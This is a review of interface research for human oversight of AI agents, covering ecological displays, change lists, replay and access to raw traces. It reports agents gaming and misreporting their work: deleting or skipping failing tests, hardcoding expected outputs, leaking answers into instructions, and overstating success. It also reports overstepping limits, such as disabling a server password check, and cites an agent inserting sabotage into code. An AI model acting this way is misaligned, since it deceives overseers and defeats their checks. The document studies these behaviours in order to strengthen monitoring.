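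The ecological display had a marked advantage only before the first alarm, and only when no procedure covered the fault. In other situations the differences were negligible. The pattern was statistically significant and accounted for about 12% of the variation in scores, after adjustment for the operators' perceived workload.

This is encouraging for overseeing agents, which also involves watching for problems that nobody listed beforehand. The small trend graphs in the improved display didn't give operators the same advantage. But the displays differed in many ways at once, so the experiment doesn't show that relations are generally more useful than trends.

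The result also comes from only six crews, so each combination of display, fault type and period had just six scores. The expert who awarded the points could presumably see which display was in use. Lau and colleagues had expected the advantage to last after the alarm. They suggest that operators may have done less problem-solving in that period because they spent some of it carrying out actions they had already planned. The controls were also the same with every display, which may have made operators behave similarly.

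### Better form or more information?

Vicente argues that people did better with 34 values than with 16 because the extra values were relevant, not simply because they had more information. Adding the temperatures of the world's major cities to the component display would also have given people more values, but nobody would expect it to improve their diagnoses. Vicente also found that people who remembered the functional values more accurately tended to diagnose better (a correlation of magnitude 0.41), while memory for the component values was more weakly correlated with diagnosis (0.20). With only 24 people, the difference between these correlations isn't strong evidence.

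The answer shows that relevance matters, but it doesn't distinguish the effect of arranging information better from the effect of adding more relevant information. In a healthy plant, an operator could in principle calculate the flow through a valve from the component settings, so displaying the flow would only save work. If the valve is blocked, the calculation is wrong because the setting is still "open" although no water is passing through. To show zero flow, a display needs a reading from a flow sensor, and the component display didn't have that reading.

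So some of the benefit in Vicente's experiment probably came from additional measurements. A designer who wants the same benefit may have to collect new data, not just redraw the existing values.

A fairer test gives both displays the same instruments. For *The Impact of Instrumentation Location and Reliability on the Performance of Operators* (1999), Reising designed an ecological display for a simulated pasteurisation plant. Reising and Penelope Sanderson compared it with a conventional diagram that showed the measured values as numbers, testing each display with a full set of instruments and with a minimal one. *Ecological Interface Design* (Bijsterbosch, 2015), a thesis on faulty sensors in air traffic control, reviews this work and reports that the ecological display with the full set led to the best diagnosis of failures.

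This suggests that form contributes something, at least when the instruments are good. But the effect was too small to show in the average across all conditions, where Reising found neither display superior for diagnosis or control.

### Distant sensors and noisy ones

The full set of instruments had dedicated sensors that supplied the data for higher-order values, such as the balances. The minimal set caused trouble because software had to derive those values from measurements taken further away. Reising found that people then diagnosed faults less accurately with the ecological display, although it still helped them detect that something was wrong and reason about it in general terms.

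In the tank example, a distant inflow meter can mislead the operator. Suppose the meter is 200 metres up the pipe. If the pipe leaks between the meter and the tank, the balance will show the same 30 missing litres as before. The operator will correctly conclude that water is escaping but will probably look for the hole in the tank.

Reising's result also weakens Vicente and Rasmussen's claim that analysis can settle a display's content, so that experiments are needed only to decide its form. Even when analysis identifies which values matter, a plant may not have sensors in the right places to calculate them.

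Noise, or error that makes a sensor's reading fluctuate, seems to do less damage. In *Ecological interface design and sensor noise*, St-Cyr, Jamieson and Vicente (2013) gradually increased the noise in some physical sensors in a later version of DURESS. At every noise level, people with the ecological display reached their targets significantly faster than people with a different display. They also had fewer and shorter swings around the target. In an earlier dissertation, *Sensor Noise and Ecological Interface Design*, St-Cyr (2006) made the same kind of comparison against a display with one indicator for each sensor.

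These findings don't contradict Reising's, because St-Cyr and colleagues measured how quickly and steadily people controlled the system, while the loss Reising found was in the accuracy of diagnosis. Reising also measured steady control, and sensor failures didn't harm it with either display. An operator can bring a tank to 40°C by watching the temperature and correcting it, without knowing which sensor is at fault, but needs to know that to diagnose the failure.

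The kind of error may also matter. Noise usually fluctuates around the true value, so an operator who watches for a while can often estimate that value. But a misplaced sensor can give the same misleading reading for as long as the fault lasts.

In the tank example, errors in the volume readings matter less over a longer period, but errors in the flow readings don't. Suppose each flow meter may be wrong by up to 2% and each volume reading by up to five litres. In the worst case, the two flow errors add up to 0.36 litres a minute and the two volume errors to ten litres. After ten minutes, ten litres are missing, but errors alone could account for 13.6. After 30 minutes, 30 litres are missing and errors could account for only 20.8, so the leak is detectable.

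It first does so after about 16 minutes. But if the leak were smaller than 0.36 litres a minute, waiting would never be enough, because a constant error in the flow meters would build up faster than the missing water.

A combined value depends on all its inputs, so it needs a margin for error that reflects all of them. For example, an alarm triggered by any missing water would go off constantly, even for a tank that doesn't leak.

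### Do visible relations hide bad data or reveal it?

Bijsterbosch describes two opposite expectations about faulty sensors. A good display of relations might expose a faulty sensor, because one bad reading breaks a relation that normally holds. The display might also make people more gullible, because a clear and convincing picture is easy to mistake for the actual state of the system.

Vicente and Rasmussen anticipated the second worry in their own paper. Someone who looks at the world directly can walk around an object to check it, but a display contains only what its designer chose to extract, so, as they put it, "You have to trust the designer." In their shoelace example, the tension in the laces would help a person diagnose a break, but the designer never thought to measure it.

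Bijsterbosch tested one remedy with 16 people who controlled simulated air traffic. Their display calculated which speeds and headings would bring an aircraft too close to another, and marked these as forbidden zones. The size and position of a zone depend on the other aircraft's reported position and speed, so a wrong report can put the zone in the wrong place. One version of the display explicitly linked the zones to the data behind them.

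People detected sensor failures better with the visible links, especially in complex traffic, but they took longer to respond to the system's advice. Bijsterbosch interprets the delay as a sign that they were using the links to check the advice before acting. Better detection is worth the delay when an overseer is deciding whether to throw away an agent's work, but not when they have ten seconds to stop a deletion.

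Some control engineers fear that people will overlook faulty sensors, and would prefer to leave the checking entirely to software, which can compare readings with a model of the system and flag any difference. Bijsterbosch argues for keeping a person involved because such a model works well only for events its designers anticipated. The two approaches can be combined, with software calculating that 30 litres are missing and raising an alarm, and a person working out whether the cause is a hole, a bad meter or a maintenance worker using a hose.

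### Marking the inputs

An interface should show the inputs beside the result and mark any that are missing, old or estimated. The table applies this rule to the leaking tank at 12:30. The effects follow from the arithmetic, and the advice in the last column is inferred from the experiments above.

| Problem with an input | Effect on the balance | What to display |
|---|---|---|
| The volume reading stopped updating at 12:00 | 60 litres seem to be missing instead of 30 | The reading's age, with the result greyed out |
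| The inflow meter sends no signal | There is no valid result | A blank result and the name of the missing input |
| Software estimates the inflow by assuming that the balance holds | Nothing ever seems to be missing | The word "estimated", with no result from the check |
| The inflow meter is far from the tank | 30 litres are missing from either the pipe or the tank | "Missing between meter and tank" |

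The third problem is the most dangerous because it looks reasonable. If the outflow is eight litres a minute and the volume is rising by one litre a minute, software could fill in an inflow of nine. The balance would then agree however badly the tank leaked. Vicente's participants could make the same mistake when they worked out missing values from the rules for normal operation.

### An extension to AI agents

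The same idea can apply to agents, although it comes from work on industrial plants and none of these experiments tested it on agents. Suppose a coding agent reports that it has converted 12 files to a new format, but the version-control system, which records every saved change to a project's files, lists nine that differ from the originals. Either number is plausible on its own, so an overseer has to compare them to see that three files need an explanation.

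If an agent reports converting 12 files to a new format but only 9 changed, the other three may already have been in that format, or the agent may have changed them and then undone the changes for a good reason. It may also have reported work it never did. A display could show "12 reported, 9 changed" and list the three files underneath, so that the overseer can open them.

The two inputs have to come from different sources. If the agent writes both the report and the list of changed files, they can agree and both be wrong. The display should also show when it last checked the folder, because if the list is ten minutes old, the agent may have converted the last three files since then.

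Mass is conserved, so a gap in a water tank's balance always means that an instrument is wrong or that water has entered or left by a route the balance doesn't count. The files an agent reports changing are only expected to match the files that changed, and they can differ even when the agent has worked honestly.

Some relations in an agent's work are stricter. In the invented run with 70 tests, the passing, failing and skipped tests should always add up to 70 unless someone has changed the set of tests. A total of 66 would show that four tests had been deleted, which a pass rate would not show.

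Even a perfect match shows only that the files changed. An agent could convert all 12 incorrectly, so someone still has to read them.

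## Showing what changed while the overseer was away

An overseer of several agents is away from each of them most of the time. An overseer who divides an hour evenly among six agents watches each for ten minutes and misses the other fifty. When overseers return to an agent, they have to find out what happened while they were away, and people are surprisingly bad at that.

People often fail to notice a change, even a large one, if they didn't watch it happen. Psychologists call this change blindness. *Naive Realism* (Smallman and St. John, 2005) recounts an experiment in which a researcher asked pedestrians for directions. During each conversation, two men carried a door between the researcher and the pedestrian, and a different person took the researcher's place behind it. Most of the pedestrians carried on without noticing.

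Normally, the movement or flicker of a change draws the eye. An overseer who was away when the change happened sees only the current state and has to reconstruct the earlier one from memory. *Getting Back Up to Speed* (St. John and Smallman, 2006) describes how the person has to recall the earlier situation, match the objects now on the screen to those from before, and compare them. But people store few details of a scene beyond those they need at the time, so they may have little to compare. Matching is also hard when objects have moved and look alike. In an agent's working folder, for example, a file called "results_2" could be an edited copy of the old results or the output of a new run.

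The experiments on recovering from an absence used simulated airspaces, ships and drones. None of them involved AI agents.

### CHEX and instant replay

CHEX, short for Change History EXplicit, is a table that Smallman designed to sit beside a map of aircraft. Software detects significant changes and adds a row for each one, giving the time, the aircraft's number and a short description. The user can sort the rows. Selecting one highlights the aircraft on the map and every other row about it.

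Smallman and St. John's *Improving Recovery from Multi-task Interruptions Using an Intelligent Change Awareness Tool* (2005) describes the first test, which took place in 2003. Undergraduates watched an airspace with 13 or 40 aircraft and reported the most threatening changes, both during normal monitoring and after a minute of mental arithmetic. Those who had only the current map correctly identified 34% of the critical changes. They had expected to do better, since their confidence ratings fell by 26% once they had tried the task.

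A plain list of changes improved performance, but adding red circles around the changed aircraft on the map didn't improve it further. Participants did best with CHEX. In the crowded airspace, they identified changes 80% faster with it than with the map alone, and 40% faster than with the circles. CHEX added both sorting and links to the plain list, so the test can't show which mattered more.

The next experiment included instant replay, which many users and human-factors professionals had expected to work well. In *Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task*, St. John, Smallman and Manes had 35 people monitor about 50 aircraft in three 15-minute scenarios. The scenarios averaged 36 significant changes each, such as an aircraft turning towards the ship or suddenly losing altitude. Five times per scenario, the screen went blank for 30 seconds or two minutes while the aircraft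 kept moving. Each participant used one of five displays.

| Display | What it added to the current map | Changes reported |
|---|---|---|
| Map only | Nothing | 60% |
| Plain replay | A replay from the start of the last interruption, at 20 times normal speed | 60% |
| Marked replay | The same replay, with red triangles on aircraft as they changed | Nearly 80% |
| Markers | Red triangles on the live map, which stayed until the participant reported the change | Few missed, but the most errors |
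| CHEX | The linked table | 100% |

Plain replay didn't help people find more changes, and it slowed them down. To find a change that had happened during an interruption, participants took an average of 32 seconds with plain replay, 23 with the map alone and 10 with CHEX. They still had to spot each change themselves in a replay running at 20 times the original speed, and they missed new changes while watching it.

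The red triangles showed which aircraft had changed but not how, so participants often guessed. A dot marked "updated" beside a file name would leave an agent's overseer with the same problem.

The perfect score for CHEX calls for some caution because its software looked for the same kinds of change that participants had to report, so they could work down the table. The experiment shows how much a correct list helps, but not what happens when the list omits important changes or fills up with unimportant ones.

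### Naive realism

Participants with plain replay used it more than 30 times per scenario, and as much in the last scenario as in the first. Smallman and St. John attribute this kind of preference to naive realism, their term for misplaced faith in people's ability to extract information from realistic displays. Seeing feels effortless, accurate and complete, so people assume that a lifelike picture will show them everything. Replay feels natural because it preserves the order and flow of events, while people underrate a table of changes because it looks nothing like the events it describes.

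Their other evidence comes from naval displays. Users preferred realistic three-dimensional icons of ships and aircraft and expected to do better with them, but they were consistently better at identifying abstract military symbols.

The heavy use of replay is weaker evidence than it seems, because those participants had no other aid. Smallman and St. John also accept that people may have a good reason to want a realistic display, since it stops designers from removing information they need. This reason is stronger for agents, which can go wrong in ways no designer expected. Naive realism is also a theory about looking at scenes, while most of a trace is text, and few people would expect to take in hours of text at a glance. The theory is still a reason not to choose between a replay and a change list by asking overseers which they prefer.

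Replay may also work better with a different design. In *Assisting Interruption Recovery in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Scott, Mercier and colleagues (2006) objected that the earlier tool didn't let users choose what to replay and highlighted no events, though its marked version did highlight changes. They built a timeline with an icon for each event. Clicking an icon showed the map as it was at that moment, and one version could also play a chosen stretch at about ten times normal speed.

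Nine students each supervised four simulated drones and left the room six times, for about two minutes each. Those with the timeline detected 90% of the events that happened while they were out, compared with 75% for those without it, but they did not recover significantly faster. Nine people divided among three displays are too few to support firm conclusions.

One of their scenarios shows when history is useful. A threat area had appeared on a drone's route, so the student had to send the drone around it. The area had been moving south while the student was away, which made the northern route the better choice. A few seconds of replay would have shown this movement, which a list entry reading "new threat area" would have left out.

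Several students found the timeline cluttered. Before acting, they relied on the threat and target icons. They used the drone status icons only to complete a report of events afterwards. Scott and colleagues therefore recommend showing only events that are relevant to the supervisor's goals.

### When a change display gets in the way

*Change detection support for supervisory controllers of highly automated systems* (Van der Kleij, Hueting and Schraagen, 2018), a Dutch study, tested arrows instead of a list. Twenty-two people, recruited as students, monitored a simulated system that holds a ship in position. The screen showed nine readings, such as wind strength and thruster power. With the aid switched on, an arrow appeared beside any reading that had risen or fallen by more than a set amount within five seconds, and stayed there.

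Each scenario ended with an alarm, and participants then chose one of six responses, from "OK" to "Detach". In half the scenarios, they spent the last two minutes before the alarm on an unrelated attention test. They rated their mental effort on a scale from 0 to 150.

| Before the alarm | Correct without arrows | Correct with arrows | Effort without arrows | Effort with arrows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
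| Doing another task | 58% | 78% | 79 | 67 |
| Watching the readings | 80% | 70% | 50 | 53 |

After an interruption, the arrows restored accuracy to about the level of people who had watched throughout, but they improved speed much less. Interrupted participants took 24 seconds to answer correctly with the arrows and 26 without them, compared with 15 for people who had watched throughout without arrows. Van der Kleij and colleagues suggest that the arrows helped people find the changes but not remember what they had been doing before they left. An interface for overseeing an agent could remind the overseer by showing their last instruction above the list of changes.

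People who had watched throughout gained nothing from the arrows. Their fall in accuracy could be chance, and the rise in effort was small, but they complained that the arrows annoyed and distracted them. (The paper's conclusion also attributes higher effort to interrupted participants who had the arrows, but the figures show the reverse.)

*Supporting dynamic change detection* (Vallières, Hodgetts and colleagues, 2016) found stronger negative effects when people who were already busy used a version of CHEX. The 51 students had to classify aircraft, judge how soon hostile ones would arrive, shoot them down, and notice when a harmless aircraft became hostile. The CHEX table listed every change, newest first, but only eight of the 33 changes in each scenario were critical.

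Students missed 15% of the critical changes with the table and 13% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But more hostile aircraft hit the ship when students had the table, and they rated their mental load at 7.2 out of 10 instead of 6.3. They looked at the table only about 2% of the time. Eye tracking also showed that students with the table more often looked at a changed aircraft, or its entry in the table, without responding to the change.

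The same table worked well when students only had to detect changes. In a second experiment with 39 other students, the 19 with the table missed fewer changes, found them sooner and reported a lower mental load than the 20 without it.

The value of a change list seems to depend on whether the overseer has attention to spare for it. An overseer who has just come back and stopped to catch up probably does, but one who is approving another agent's request probably doesn't. An interface could open the full list when the overseer returns and reduce it to a single unobtrusive line during live monitoring. St. John and Smallman suggest a similar division. In a simulated team mission, they found that putting new messages directly on the map worked better than making users open them, but they think the extra clutter may be worthwhile only right after an interruption.

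### Building a change list for an agent

Suppose the overseer of the invented coding agent looks in at minute 10 and comes back at minute 50. The software should set the baseline at minute 10 and label it "since your last visit". It also needs to define a visit, because if a two-second glance resets the baseline, the software will stop showing changes the overseer never read. It is safer to keep each entry until the overseer marks it as read, much as CHEX greyed out a row only after the participant had reported the change. If two people oversee the same agent, each needs a separate baseline.

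The next step is to rank the changes by consequence. A reasonable order puts actions that reach outside the project or can't be undone at the top, then changes to tests, limits and permissions, then progress, then routine edits. This order is a judgement and doesn't come from an experiment. Vallières and colleagues recommend ranking because their table gave critical and trivial changes equal prominence. They also warn that any automatic ranking will make mistakes and that people may rely on it too much, so the interface should keep low-ranked entries in the list, below the others.

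Repeated changes can share an entry. If the agent failed 31 times to install the same package, one line with the count and the times of the first and last attempts is enough. The software should group attempts only when the action and the outcome match. If the agent then succeeded by downloading the package from an unfamiliar website, that attempt needs its own line.

The list has to keep showing changes that were later reversed, so the software has to build it from events in the trace, not by comparing two snapshots. Suppose the agent turned off a password check on a shared server at minute 24 and restored it at minute 37. Both snapshots show the check on, but the server was open for 13 minutes. The entry for this change should keep the rank it had while the check was off.

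Each entry should link to the step in the trace where the change happened, and selecting a file should bring up every entry about it. An entry for a revised plan can open the old and new versions together, since users of one agent interface have asked to see what changed.

The finished list might look like this:

| Since your last visit at minute 10 | When |
|---|---|
| Password check on the shared server turned off, then restored | Minutes 24 to 37 |
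| One test now accepts answers within 5% instead of an exact match | Minute 18 |
| 14 more tests passing, none of them in the last ten minutes | Minutes 10 to 50 |
| Package installation failed 31 times | Minutes 33 to 49 |
| 46 files edited | Minutes 11 to 48 |

### Three ways to catch up on 40 minutes

Two obvious alternatives to the list are a page showing the agent's current state and a replay of everything since minute 10. The comparison below uses the same invented run, with the replay at 20 times normal speed.

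| | Current state | Full replay | Ranked change list |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the overseer gets | 66 of 70 tests passing, 950,000 tokens used | Every step in order | Five entries, most serious first |
| The looser test | Counts as a normal pass | Half a second on screen, if the edit originally took ten seconds | Second entry |
| The open server | No sign of it | Visible briefly, if the overseer is looking at the right place | First entry |
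| Main cost | The overseer has to remember minute 10 | Two minutes, in which the agent uses about 50,000 more tokens | It depends on what the detector looks for |

The current state is the quickest of the three for checking only whether the agent is still running. Replay suits a short stretch where the order of events matters, such as the few minutes before the agent loosened the test. It should run slowly enough to read, and the overseer should be able to start it from the entry in the list. The list is the best starting point for deciding whether to let the agent continue, but this conclusion is extrapolated from the naval and drone experiments, which did not test it with AI agents.

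### What a change list misses

A list of changes omits anything that should have changed and didn't. In the Dutch ship simulation, readings normally fluctuated a little, so one that stopped moving could mean a broken sensor. A thruster whose power stayed frozen while the ship drifted was also a warning sign. The arrows marked only rises and falls, so a frozen reading got no arrow.

An overseer can also miss conditions that were already bad. In one of the Dutch scenarios, the wave height and the ship's roll were above their limits from the start. The only arrow was beside a third reading, but the correct response, "Detach", depended on all three. A change list therefore needs the current state next to it, with any reading outside its limits marked.

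An agent might save no work for 40 minutes, never run the security check the overseer asked for, or continue as before when told to try something else. To catch these failures, the software needs a list of expected events with deadlines. It can then add an entry such as "No version saved since minute 9; expected every ten minutes". This works only for expectations that somebody has written down.

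The detector will also miss changes that its rules don't cover. Rules about tests, limits and permissions won't reveal that the agent has switched to last year's sales data or started writing to a supplier. St. John and Smallman recommend simple "trip wires" for significant changes but acknowledge that "significant" is difficult to define. Defining it is harder for an agent that can use any program on a computer than for an aircraft that can only turn, climb, descend, change speed, and switch its equipment on or off.

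One partial remedy is to show how much the rules left out, with a line such as "212 other actions matched no rule", and let the overseer open a random sample. But if four of those actions matter and the overseer checks ten, the chance of finding at least one of the four is about 18%. When no action matches a rule, the interface should therefore display "No listed changes" instead of "Nothing changed".

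## Keeping the raw trace within reach

A change list shows only the kinds of change its designer thought to include. To find anything else, an overseer has to read the trace and the files and tool outputs behind it. The strongest reason to keep these raw records within reach is that a derived value can improve without any improvement in the work.

### Four deleted tests

At minute 50, the hypothetical coding agent has 66 of 70 tests passing, a pass rate of 94%. If it deletes the four failing tests, the rate rises to 100%, and an overseer who sees only this number will think the job is done.

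In *AI Deleted My Tests and Said 'All Tests Pass'*, Nam describes leaving an agent overnight to translate typia, a tool for checking data, into another programming language. In the morning, the agent correctly reported that all tests passed. But it had deleted every failing test, which made the test folder 70% smaller, and a comparison with the previous version showed that two-thirds of the core logic was missing.

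Nam then forbade any changes to the tests. On the second attempt, the agent obeyed, but it ran the original program to collect the correct outputs and copied them into the new code. This took 8 billion tokens, so many that Nam first assumed the dashboard was broken. The token count was a warning sign, but Nam had to open a file of the new code to find out what had happened. On the third attempt, the agent edited the test settings to skip the tests it couldn't pass.

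The table adapts these tricks, and some others, to the invented run. The pass rate is 100% in every row.

| What the agent did to the last four tests | Tests passing | Raw record that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed the faults they had found | 70 of 70 | The changed lines of the program |
| Deleted them | 66 of 66 | The delete command in the trace |
| Changed the settings so that they never run | 66 of 66 | The edited settings file |
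| Loosened them until they passed | 70 of 70 | The edited lines of the tests |
| Replaced them with four trivial tests | 70 of 70 | The old and new tests side by side |
| Copied the expected answers into the program | 70 of 70 | The program's code |

Showing the total beside the pass rate would expose the second and third rows. The other four rows would still look like a real gain of four tests, and someone has to read what the agent wrote to tell them apart.

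A warning that the agent has edited a test file wouldn't help much. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) reports an experiment in which four coding agents edited test files in 445 of 504 steps, because the task asked for new tests. A better automatic check is to run the original tests, with their original settings, on the new program. That experiment had no step where the agent's version passed its tests but failed the original ones. In the invented run, this check would catch every trick in the table except the last.

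Coding agents seem to rarely delete tests outright. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of performance problems they fixed, found that only three of the 472 fixes that changed tests removed any. But 44% modified existing tests, and a count can't show whether a modified test is as strict as before.

The research organisation Transluce looked for a wider range of tricks in *measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*. A language model judged 8,600 real coding sessions, and a second model challenged its most serious findings. In about 2% of the sessions, an agent severely weakened the checks on its own work, for example by disabling tests. Agents also severely overstated their success in about 2% of the sessions. One user's sessions accounted for almost half of the severe cases of weakened checks, so the rate for most users may be lower.

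An agent's own tests can be misleading even when the agent doesn't cheat. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build software in stages, 74% of stages ended with the agent's own tests passing. Only 53% of those stages passed a set of hidden tests, barely more than the 50% pass rate across all stages.

Zhao and colleagues recorded a similar case for their AgentGUI study. An agent had to improve the instructions given to a model that answers medical questions. In one run, the score reached 100% on the practice questions but only 42% on the final test, because the agent had written the practice answers into the instructions, which its task forbade. In another run, the agent noticed it was doing this and started rewriting the instructions. It finished with 40% on the practice questions and 45% on the test. An overseer who compared only the practice scores would have picked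 the first run, even though it did worse on the test.

### Three studies at Microsoft Research

Raw records help only if people can find the important parts. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this problem using Magentic-UI, an agent that can browse the web, run code and edit files. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who already knew something about agents.

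In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time. They could read the agent's plan, a description of each action and summaries of groups of actions, and could look at screenshots. Even with a person checking, the result was wrong in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of 10 attempts to collect recipes, and 10 of 12 attempts to work out the savings from an annual aquarium pass. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of those six participants noticed.

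Many participants found the trace long and repetitive, which made small errors hard to find. But in one case the log itself was wrong. A participant who was ordering a pizza added garlic puffs and fries, and believed the log's record that the agent had put three items in the cart, when the cart in the browser held only two.

That log entry was raw in that nobody had summarised it, but it was still the agent's account of the cart, and the cart itself was visible only in the browser. A trace contains both the agent's descriptions and direct records such as tool outputs and screenshots. When an overseer wants to check a claim, the interface should open the direct record, because the agent's description may contain the same mistake as the summary.

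Participants also wanted some derived information. Three asked to see more clearly what had changed between the agent's old plan and its revised one, although they could already read both.

The second study compared three ways to summarise a finished run. The flowchart showed the agent's actions in order. The citation design was a short text with links to the supporting screenshots. The specification design listed the requirements for a correct answer, such as searching for trains on a Friday, and the agent's assumptions, such as that a family wanted a museum membership without guests. Participants had to decide whether the agent's answer was right, and the full trace was always available beside the summary.

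| Summary | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The flowchart may have done worst because a sensible sequence of steps is reassuring. One participant accepted a wrong answer because "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". A flowchart can show that the agent visited the right website without showing that it misread the price there.

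These percentages are a weak basis for ranking the designs. For wrong answers, they correspond to nine, 12 and 15 correct judgements out of 23, and each design had its own three tasks, so the specification may have had easier ones. The specification also took the longest, and participants turned to the full trace eight times with it, compared with four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations. When eight of the participants ranked the designs and the original interface by how well each would help them check an answer, the original came first, narrowly ahead of the specification. But the original came last when all 12 participants ranked them by preference.

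The third study compared a new design with a version of the original interface, using 12 new participants. The new design placed a list of requirements and assumptions beside the trace. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross. Clicking an item scrolled to the relevant text and screenshot and highlighted them, so the study also tested drill-down. Each participant judged four answers with each design, two right and two wrong.

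Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the results as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results, with a small correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. For example, participants who correctly rejected a wrong answer took 41 seconds less with the new design. The typical spread of their times was about 62 seconds, so g is about minus two-thirds, with the minus sign showing that the time fell.

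| Measure | Original | New design | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to correctly reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Judgements that were correct | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

Each interval gives the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. All three are wide, and the first two include zero, so the study can't rule out that the new design made no difference to speed or accuracy. The design saved an average of only 12 seconds across all answers, right and wrong.

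The averages in the paper imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each design, and that the small rise in accuracy came entirely from two right answers that participants rejected when they used the original. The new design may have helped people find errors sooner, but it didn't help them find more, and when they missed one, they were more confident that the agent was right than with the original.

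The ticks may explain the extra confidence. The researchers wrote them by hand to match the agent's own reasoning, so a requirement that the agent wrongly believed it had met still got a green tick. A participant who took the tick as an independent check was really relying on the agent's claim a second time. (A tick from a separate model would have that model's labelling errors instead.)

The links brought people to the raw record. All 12 participants used the text of the trace at some point, compared with half of those in the second study. But they often checked only the easy things, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed an error elsewhere. Participants could also browse the web, and many redid the task themselves, which may have made the two designs look more alike than they would in everyday use.

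Some errors leave nothing in the trace to link to. For example, several participants wondered whether the agent had missed a better source, but a display can't link to a page the agent never opened. It can partly make up for this by listing what the agent looked for and failed to find. Participants in the second study valued having this information in the specification.

### The nearest test of derived values

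The AgentGUI study reports more favourable results for a redesigned interface. Its eight participants were more accurate as well as faster with the redesign, answering 93% of questions correctly, compared with 80% with the existing dashboard. Part of this difference comes from one participant, who scored 50% with the dashboard.

The questions about how the agent had spent its time come closest to a test of derived values. With AgentGUI, participants could read durations from a chart. With the dashboard, they had to calculate them by subtracting one message's timestamp from another's. Zhao and colleagues report a p-value of 0.008 for the 59-second difference on these questions. This is the lowest value possible in their test with eight people, and it means that every participant was faster with the chart.

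But participants were also 74 seconds faster on questions about the files the agent had produced, and neither interface had to calculate anything for those. So better arrangement alone can produce a gain at least as large as the one on the time questions. A fair test of derived values would change only whether the screen showed timestamps or durations.

The questions were also easier than an overseer's real job in that each was about a particular fact, and the quiz included directions on where to look for that kind of information. An overseer usually doesn't know which fact matters. This may be why AgentGUI improved accuracy while the new Magentic-UI design barely did.

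Several newer studies compare a raw log with a reorganised one, but none tests a computed change on its own. *Graphectory Viewer* (Jyu, Liu and Jabbarvand, 2026) turns traces from coding agents into graphs. Each distinct action is one node, and clicking on a node opens the original reasoning, command and output. Five people had to find traces with certain features, such as a command repeated at least 20 times. They got 2 of 25 answers right with a command-line log viewer and 21 of 25 with the graphs.

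The study's design partly explains the size of this gap. Everyone used the log viewer before the graphs, and the tasks suited a visual search. Counting repeated commands, for example, is easy when software has already grouped them. The study still shows that offering only the raw log is impractical. The graphs averaged 35 nodes, while the traces in the researchers' collection averaged 35,664 lines and about three million characters, which would take around 35 hours to read at 240 words a minute.

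*Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea with 14 researchers, who reviewed runs of about 84 minutes on research topics they had chosen. Its interface draws the run as a tree, with branches for the directions the agent pursued, postponed or rejected. The comparison interface logged the same information, but participants often couldn't find the rejected options in the log. They rated their understanding of the agent's decisions at 6.0 out of 7 with the tree and 3.8 with the log, and reported a lower workload with the tree.

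Those are ratings, so they don't show that anyone understood the run better. On harder questions, such as whether two findings contradicted each other, some participants found the interfaces equally useful, because they had to read the documents either way.

*ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi et al., 2026) found a similar limit when people supervise live agents. Sixteen developers used several coding agents at once, with and without tools that included a planner, a log of each run and a dashboard showing which agents needed attention. With the tools, they completed 63% more tasks per minute and used about one more agent at peak, but they didn't feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting an agent. The paper recommends pairing the overview with an easy way back to the evidence developers need to judge the work.

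Easy access to the raw trace doesn't guarantee that anyone will read it. Long and colleagues cite an experiment with more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to detect sabotage that a coding agent had inserted. Even with an explicit warning on the screen, 56% accepted the malicious code. Many had barely reviewed the code.

### A layout with the trace one step away

These findings support a layered layout. The overseer first sees the derived value next to the numbers it was computed from. One click opens the exact entry in the trace, and another opens the files involved. Here is how it would look after the hypothetical agent deleted the four tests.

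| Layer | On the screen | What the overseer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Derived value | 100% of tests passing, up from 94% | The agent may have finished |
| Inputs | 66 passing before, 66 passing now; total down from 70 to 66 | Four tests have gone, and no more pass than before |
| Trace entry | The delete command, with the steps around it | When the agent deleted them and what reason it gave |
| Files | The four tests as they were at minute 50 | Whether the program still needs them |

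The last two layers matter because the numbers are the same whether or not the agent had a legitimate reason to delete the tests. The overseer might, for example, have asked it to remove the feature those tests covered.

The link should open the entry in context. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) suggests reading around a moment of interest, for example the five turns before and after it, and notes that this can be more useful than reading the whole transcript. In the case of the deleted tests, the steps before the command might show that the agent tried to fix the faults and gave up.

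*Project Progress Desk* (Ye, Wang et al., 2026) describes a working interface with most of these layers. The interface shows a progress bar for each project, calculated from a weighted checklist. In the paper's example, the number of test runs an agent has finished rises from 17 to 23 out of 30. The 30 runs make up 30% of the project, so the six new ones raise its progress from 58.4% to 64.4%. A user can open the checklist and the supporting files to see where the increase came from. Progress based only on an agent's estimate appears in a lighter shade, with the date of the estimate.

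For each supporting file, the interface also stores a hash, which is a short code calculated from the file's contents. If the file changes later, the code no longer matches, and the interface flags the project. This check can detect changes to the record behind a number, but it can't show that the record was right in the first place. An agent could report 23 runs it never did and supply a file that lists them. About 30 people in the researchers' laboratory use the interface, but the researchers have not yet run a controlled comparison.

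The evidence for the layout is uneven, as the table shows.

| Part of the layout | What studies of people reviewing agents have tested | What remains inference |
|---|---|---|
| Derived value first | Zhao and colleagues found faster answers with an interface that included a chart of durations | That rates, trends and projections help too |
| Inputs beside it | Nothing directly | That overseers will notice a changed total, as the arithmetic would allow |
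| One step to the trace entry | Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, and Jyu and colleagues, tested links as part of larger designs | That the links themselves help, and that people will catch more errors with them |
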